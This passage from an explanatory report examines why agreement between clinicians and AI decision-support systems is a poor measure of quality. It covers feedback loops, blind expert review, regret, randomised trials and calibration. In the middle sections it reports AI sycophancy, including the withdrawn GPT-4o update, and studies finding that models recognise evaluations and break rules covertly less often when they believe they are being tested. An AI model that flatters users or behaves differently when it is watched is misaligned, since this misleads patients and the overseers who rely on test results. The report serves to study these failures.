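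Campagner and colleagues applied a set of such measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, involving 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot. The AI had the most influence on X-ray readings. Clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stick to their first decisions, so they missed some of the benefit of good advice.

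Influence also depends on who receives the advice. Among the Watson studies that Oehring and colleagues review, ten oncologists changed their decisions in 5% of cases after seeing the program's options. Oncologists whom McNamara and colleagues classed as novices changed theirs in 39%. A hospital with many inexperienced doctors could therefore report high agreement with a system that experts would often overrule.

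Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked for a first decision may become attached to it, and that in much real work nobody makes an independent decision before the advice appears. They analyze the case where the advice and the task arrive together. In that case, the researcher can see whether a person followed the advice but not what they would have done without it.

### When influenced decisions become data

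Once doctors have used a system for a year, their decisions go into the same archive as the earlier ones. Developers may then use that archive to train or test the next system.

In the clinic where clinicians adopted half of System D's disagreements, the year's records contain 90 errors instead of 60. A new system that copies these records perfectly will have 100% agreement and make 90 errors. D has not changed, but it scores 97% against the new records, so it seems to have improved by three points. A developer who adds a deviation penalty to keep the next system close to human decisions will in part be keeping it close to D.

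In the clinic that used System C, the same process helps, because the new records contain only 30 errors. The loop passes on whatever clinicians learned from the first system, good or bad, and the agreement rates are identical in both clinics. The loop also destroys evidence. The older records contained 60 cases in which clinicians rightly disagreed with D, but half of those disagreements are missing from the new records and can't be recovered from the decisions alone.

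*Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* reuses the OncoDoc2 archive. It draws on 1,886 breast cancer decisions that the board at Tenon made between 2007 and 2009, when it routinely used OncoDoc2. These decisions are reasonable data on how a board treats patients with the program's help, but a language model that agrees with them is partly agreeing with OncoDoc2.

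El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops of this kind make very large gaps between test and real performance more likely, and therefore strong forms of Goodhart's law too, though they call this part of their argument speculative. The clinic example requires only that clinicians sometimes take bad advice and that the archive records those decisions in the same way as the rest, so it holds even without such gaps.

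### Telling people what they already think

A system can also raise agreement by changing its advice to match the user's view. If the clinic's software can see a doctor's provisional decision, it can reach 100% agreement by repeating that decision. All 60 errors remain, and the doctors may now feel more confident in them. Researchers call this tendency in language models sycophancy.

Agreement can become the target when developers train a model on people's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had started to flatter users and endorse what they said too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened another signal that had limited the tendency. The update had done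 well in standard evaluations and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Users may not object, which makes the problem harder to notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

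The conflicts were personal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to doctors discussing patients, but the finding still weakens the case for treating trust as a sign of good advice. The military triage studies found that people trust a decision-maker somewhat more when it chooses as they would, and a model can gain that trust by agreeing with people without sharing their values.

### Passing the test

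In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, someone knows what the measure is and has their own reasons to score well on it. A vendor can raise its score without falsifying anything by choosing which cases to include. Suppose 800 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are clear-cut and all 60 of a system's disagreements are among the other 200. The vendor reports 94% agreement on the full set. If it drops half of the difficult cases as "incomplete", and with them half of the disagreements, it can report 97%. If it drops all 200 difficult cases, it can report 100%.

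Vendors can also choose a generous definition of a match, such as the rule that gave Watson credit for options it listed only "for consideration". It is often hard to tell whether such choices are strategic. Tian and colleagues had a sensible reason to exclude patients whose cases Watson did not cover, but the exclusion still raised the agreement rate. The internal criticism of IBM's concordance studies that STAT reported suggests more strongly that some choices were strategic.

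A product can also behave differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can develop the ability to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Tumour-board studies probably look like tests too, because they present a tidy case summary and a fixed list of options, unlike a doctor's notes on a busy ward.

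Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it can. Models were less likely to break rules covertly when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them than when they did not. The researchers designed the situations to elicit misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that medical software imitates doctors more closely during a trial. But if a system can recognise a test, its agreement rate in that test may not show how it behaves with patients, which is what a hospital needs to know.

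## What should be measured alongside agreement?

An agreement rate shows how often a system and the clinicians differ, but not which of them was right. A hospital can find out by asking independent experts to review the disagreements. For each patient, the experts see the two decisions in random order, without knowing which came from the system, and choose the better one. Hiding the source keeps them from favouring their colleagues or deferring to the software.

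### Blind review

If the experts are always right, a review of every case in the referral clinic would give these results:

| System | Disagreements the system got right | Disagreements the clinicians got right | Errors both made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies the clinicians | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B: never refers | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| C: always right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| D: departs only where the clinicians were right | 0 | 60 | 60 |

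C and D have the same agreement and kappa, but the experts side with C in all 60 of its disagreements with the clinicians and with D in none of its own. The disagreements also show whether each system makes more or fewer errors than the clinicians. B makes 40 more (70 − 30), and C makes 60 fewer.

If experts review only disagreements, they will find none of System A's 60 errors, because it never disagrees with anyone. The blind test of Watson in Bangkok had the same gap, since the panel judged only the pairs of treatments that differed. A hospital therefore has to review some agreements too.

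It doesn't need many to discover that there is a problem. If 6% of the agreed decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of n is:

1 − 0.94ⁿ

If 6% of agreed decisions were wrong, the hospital would have to review 49 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A sample of that size would contain about three errors on average. Measuring the error rate to within two percentage points would require reviewing about 350 of the clinic's 1,000 cases. If only 1% of agreed decisions were wrong, the hospital would have to review 299 to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

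Experts make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when they review agreements than when they review disagreements. If each expert judges 90% of cases correctly, they would still prefer C's decision in about 54 of its 60 disagreements and D's in only about six, so the two systems remain easy to tell apart. But an expert who reviewed all 1,000 of A's decisions would flag about 54 of the 60 real errors and about 94 correct decisions. Counting only the cases that two experts flag independently would leave about 49 real errors and nine false alarms.

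Adding a second expert reviewer doesn't help if both reviewers learned the same wrong rule as the clinicians. Reviewers also usually work from the written record, so they may fault a clinician for acting on something that was obvious in the room but not recorded.

### Counting what each departure costs

The table above treats every error as equally bad. Regret, the utility lost compared with the best available decision, does not.

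Suppose again that a missed referral does 20 units of harm and an unnecessary one does 1. For a patient with a probability q of needing a specialist, the expected harm of the two options differs by 21q − 1 units. The clinic could accept any decision with a regret of up to 0.5 units. It would then accept either choice for patients with a q between 2.4% and 7.1%. Outside that range, a wrong decision would count according to its regret, up to 20 units for sending home someone who certainly needs a specialist.

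The clinic needs risk estimates that do not come from the system it is testing, since a system will usually look good by its own estimates. It also has to decide how much worse a missed referral is than an unnecessary one, because the ranking can depend on that ratio. Suppose a fifth system misses 20 referrals and makes 100 unnecessary ones, while the clinicians miss 30 and make 30 unnecessary ones. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the system does less harm than the clinicians (500 units against 630), but at 5 to 1 it does slightly more (200 against 180). The ranking changes at 7 to 1. Publishing that figure would let readers who disagree about the exact ratio see whether their disagreement affects the ranking.

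### A driving test for values

Regret can also serve as a definition of alignment. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues call a policy ε-aligned if, judged by the human's values, it comes within ε of the best possible result from every situation:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

V*(s) is the expected long-run utility of following the best policy from situation s, and V^π(s) is the expected long-run utility of following the system's policy from there. The system is misaligned if V^π(s) is more than ε below V*(s) in even one situation, even if its average performance is excellent.

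Checking every situation would take too long, so Brown and colleagues look for a short test, which they compare to a driver's test, that any system can take. For the clinic's problem, two questions are enough. Suppose its doctors would refer a patient with a 6% risk but not one with a 4% risk. The system gives a weight m to missed referrals and u to unnecessary ones, and always prefers the option with less expected harm. If it prefers to refer the first patient, 0.06m is greater than 0.94u, so m is more than about 15.7 times u. If it prefers not to refer the second, 0.04m is less than 0.96u, so m is less than 24 times u. Any such system that passes both questions will refer everyone above 6% and nobody below 4%. A question about a patient with a 60% risk would add nothing, because its answer follows from the first one.

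Brown and colleagues build longer tests in the same way. Each question rules out some sets of weights, and their method drops the questions that rule out nothing new. In one small simulated world, a robot must cross an island to reach a goal. Two questions are enough to verify its values there: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

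Another experiment used a driving simulation in which the tester's values had to be inferred from preferences between pairs of routes. When a program simulated the human, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed six questions, chosen from 100 preferences. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

The proofs assume that the system acts rationally on fixed values, and that those values are a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. If the clinic's system also gave weight to the cost of appointments, its two correct answers would guarantee much less. A system that recognises the test might state preferences that it does not act on.

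A tester who can only observe which action a system chooses cannot verify exact alignment, because the system might choose differently the next time it faces the same situation. An agreement rate is based only on such observations, so even a rate of 100% would not prove that a system is aligned.

### Randomising who sees the advice

Reviews and tests of values examine the system on its own, but in most decision support a person makes the final decision. An experiment can measure how the person and system perform together by showing the system's advice in a random half of cases and comparing the results with the other half.

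Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomizing the advice clinicians see also overcomes much of the selective labels problem, which leaves the referral clinic with no findings for the patients it sends home. Suppose the clinic randomly assigns 3,000 patients to three groups of 1,000 that differ only in the advice their clinicians see, and that clinicians adopt the advice in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

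| | No advice | Advice from C | Advice from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred patients who needed a specialist | 70 | 85 | 55 |
| Referred patients who did not | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Change in errors | – | −30 | +30 |

The clinic never finds out how many patients its clinicians wrongly sent home in each group. But randomisation makes the number of patients who need a specialist about the same in each group, so if clinicians with C's advice find 15 more of these patients, they must also miss 15 fewer. They also make 15 fewer unnecessary referrals, for a total of 30 fewer errors. Clinicians would agree with the advice 97% of the time in both the second and third groups. The clinic can confirm C's extra referrals with this experiment, which it could not do with its old records.

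The method assumes that the advice affects patients only through the clinician's decision. It would fail if, for example, a doctor told patients about an alarming score and they sought help elsewhere. It also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in the next. That is a bigger concern in a clinic, because a doctor who learns something from the system will apply that lesson to later patients, even without seeing advice about them. Randomising doctors instead of patients reduces this problem but requires more doctors.

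### A risk score for judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decided whether an arrested person could go free on a signed promise to return or had to post cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history.

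Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The judge's error rate was essentially unchanged, whether an error meant misjudging who would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. An evaluator who measured only agreement would therefore have recorded a modest success, even though the decisions had not improved.

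They also estimated what would have happened if the score had made the decisions alone. They could estimate only a range, because nobody knows what the people the judge held on cash bail would have done if released. The range is narrower when the judge and the score agree more often, so agreement is useful here as a guide to how precise the estimate can be. The score was harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge had not seen the score, the score recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. On its own, the score would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also too harsh.

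Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the score under different assumptions about how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to a wrong release. For missed court dates, the judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

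These were interim data, but the final results look similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions moved modestly towards the score's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% could leave without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of all people whose hearings included the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

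Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons: the score may have predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not under the other. If so, even perfect advice could have changed the outcomes very little.

This also complicates the error rates in the earlier analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended after an ordinary release, even if they would also have offended on bail. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that judging a decision by what would have happened under both options requires stronger assumptions.

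### Better decisions, same patient outcomes

Evaluations of language models in medicine have typically used past cases, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first large trials to measure what happened to patients, which took place in Kenya in 2025. In 16 clinics, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors in Kenyan primary care, to use their electronic records with or without a language model's help. The officers saw 9,691 patients, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

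According to ReachMD, a medical education site, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model's help and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model did improve the officers' notes and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and the clinical decisions as better.

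The trial does not show that the model was useless to patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 points more, and would be somewhat wider after accounting for each officer treating many patients. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of nearly a fifth in treatment failures, and also with a larger rise. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. By a simple calculation, a trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

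Few hospitals could run a trial of that size for every new version of a model. It is more practical to judge the decisions than to wait for rare outcomes. Penda Health, the same clinic network, had already done this with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without a tool that warns of possible errors, and independent physicians rated the quality of care. Reviews like this can detect smaller improvements than an outcome trial of the same size, but they again rely on expert opinion, and the Kenyan trial shows that decisions that look better may not produce a measurable benefit. Penda Health staff co-wrote both studies, and OpenAI staff co-wrote *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*.

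### Matching the user's own confidence

Advice can also fail because people don't know when to trust it. Many systems therefore show a confidence figure with their advice, and developers try to calibrate these figures. If a calibrated system estimates a 40% chance that each of many patients needs a specialist, about 40% of them should turn out to need one.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that calibration isn't enough. Suppose each cell of this invented table covers the same number of patients and gives the share who need a specialist:

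| | System's estimate is 20% | System's estimate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is not worried | 5% | 50% |
| Doctor is worried | 35% | 30% |

The system is perfectly calibrated because the columns average 20% and 40%, matching its estimates. The doctor's worry is also informative, because referral is slightly more often the right decision when she is worried than when she is not. Suppose a missed referral is twice as bad as an unnecessary one, so the doctor should refer patients whose risk is above a third. When she is worried, the best rule is to refer if the estimate is 20% but not if it is 40%. No sensible doctor would adopt that rule, because she would expect a higher estimate to be a stronger reason to refer.

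Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence human-aligned if this cannot happen. When the system's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise, or one rises and the other stays the same, the true probability must never fall:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Y = 1 means the patient needs a specialist, h is the doctor's confidence in this before she sees the advice, and b is the system's confidence. If the condition holds, some rule that trusts higher figures more is provably the best possible. If it holds only approximately, the loss is limited.

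This sense of "alignment" differs from the others in the report. It concerns neither values nor matching decisions, so a system could satisfy it while often disagreeing with the doctor, or while helping a doctor pursue bad aims more efficiently.

One way to achieve this is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the system would give an unworried doctor estimates of 5% and 50%, and a worried one 35% and 30%. The system needs a measure of the doctor's worry before it gives advice, which adds a step for her in every case.

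Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on data from four tasks in which people made yes-or-no judgements with a system's help. People tended to make better decisions on the tasks where the system's confidence was more closely aligned with theirs. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The pair published further evidence in 2025 that closer alignment is associated with better decisions.

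The follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), asks how quickly someone could learn to use the advice well. Let H be the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes, B the number the system can report, and T the number of decisions. The total regret then grows as follows:

without alignment, in the worst case: at least in proportion to √(H · B · T)

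with perfect alignment: at most in proportion to √(H · T · log T)

B drops out of the second formula because the person learns about many other cases from each one. Once a doctor knows that referring is right at an estimate of 40%, she can infer that it is also right at 50%. Without alignment, she might have to learn about every estimate separately.

In experiments on data from two studies with human participants, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could achieve lower regret than one that did not, even where alignment was imperfect. The experiments used the algorithm in place of a person, so they do not show that people learn faster. The algorithm also received the correct answer after every decision. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics before a test result arrives get such feedback, but the referral clinic's doctors get none for most patients they send home.

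### Outcomes are proxies too

Most of these methods treat some recorded outcome as the truth. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, object that the outcome is often only a stand-in for what people care about, so good human judgement can look like error.

Risk scores tend to rate young defendants as likely to be arrested again. Judges sometimes release them anyway, because they consider young people less to blame. If re-arrest is the standard, many of these releases will look like failures to follow good advice. An evaluator might then train judges to defer to the score, even though they disagreed with it because they were considering blame, which the score leaves out. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, since police arrest some people without good reason and never catch others.

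Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar gap in child welfare. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, as a proxy for abuse and neglect. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they want to know whether the child is safe now.

A decision can also change the outcome used to judge it. If a social worker opens an investigation and the family gets help that prevents abuse, the records show no abuse, and the investigation may look unnecessary. Guerdan and colleagues identify selective labels as a third problem. Randomising the advice addresses much of this problem, but it doesn't make re-arrest a good measure of danger to society.

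The choice of outcome needs as much scrutiny as agreement does. Measuring treatment failure within 14 days, for example, will not reveal a cancer that a clinician overlooked. If several outcomes are recorded over different periods, evaluators are more likely to notice when a system does well on one outcome but causes harm on another. Experts can also review a sample of cases in which a person overrode the system's advice but the recorded outcome later seemed to support it, and judge whether the person had a good reason.

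### When no outcome can settle it

No later event will show whether a medic should have treated a thief or the person who tried to stop him. Researchers can count deaths in a randomised trial, but they can't use that count to determine which patient had the stronger claim to treatment.

A panel can judge whether each decision is defensible, which allows for more than one acceptable answer. Its members should not know who made the decision, and they should include potential patients, who also have a stake in how medics choose.

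The panel can also test the reasons given for a decision. Suppose a system treats the less injured of two patients first and explains that he was hurt while stopping a thief. The panel can swap the roles, so that the less injured patient is now the thief. If the system still treats him first, moral merit was not its real reason. The panel should test people's stated reasons in the same way.

The human ceiling, meaning the share of experienced medics' decisions that the panel finds defensible, is the benchmark for the system's results. If that share is 85% and the system's is 83%, the system is doing about as well as the medics, and with 200 decisions from each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Giving the panel a few cases twice would show how consistent its verdicts are.

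This still measures agreement with people, but the panel has had time to think, has heard the reasons, and does not know whose decision it is judging. Usually, none of this is true of the people who made the decisions in an archive.
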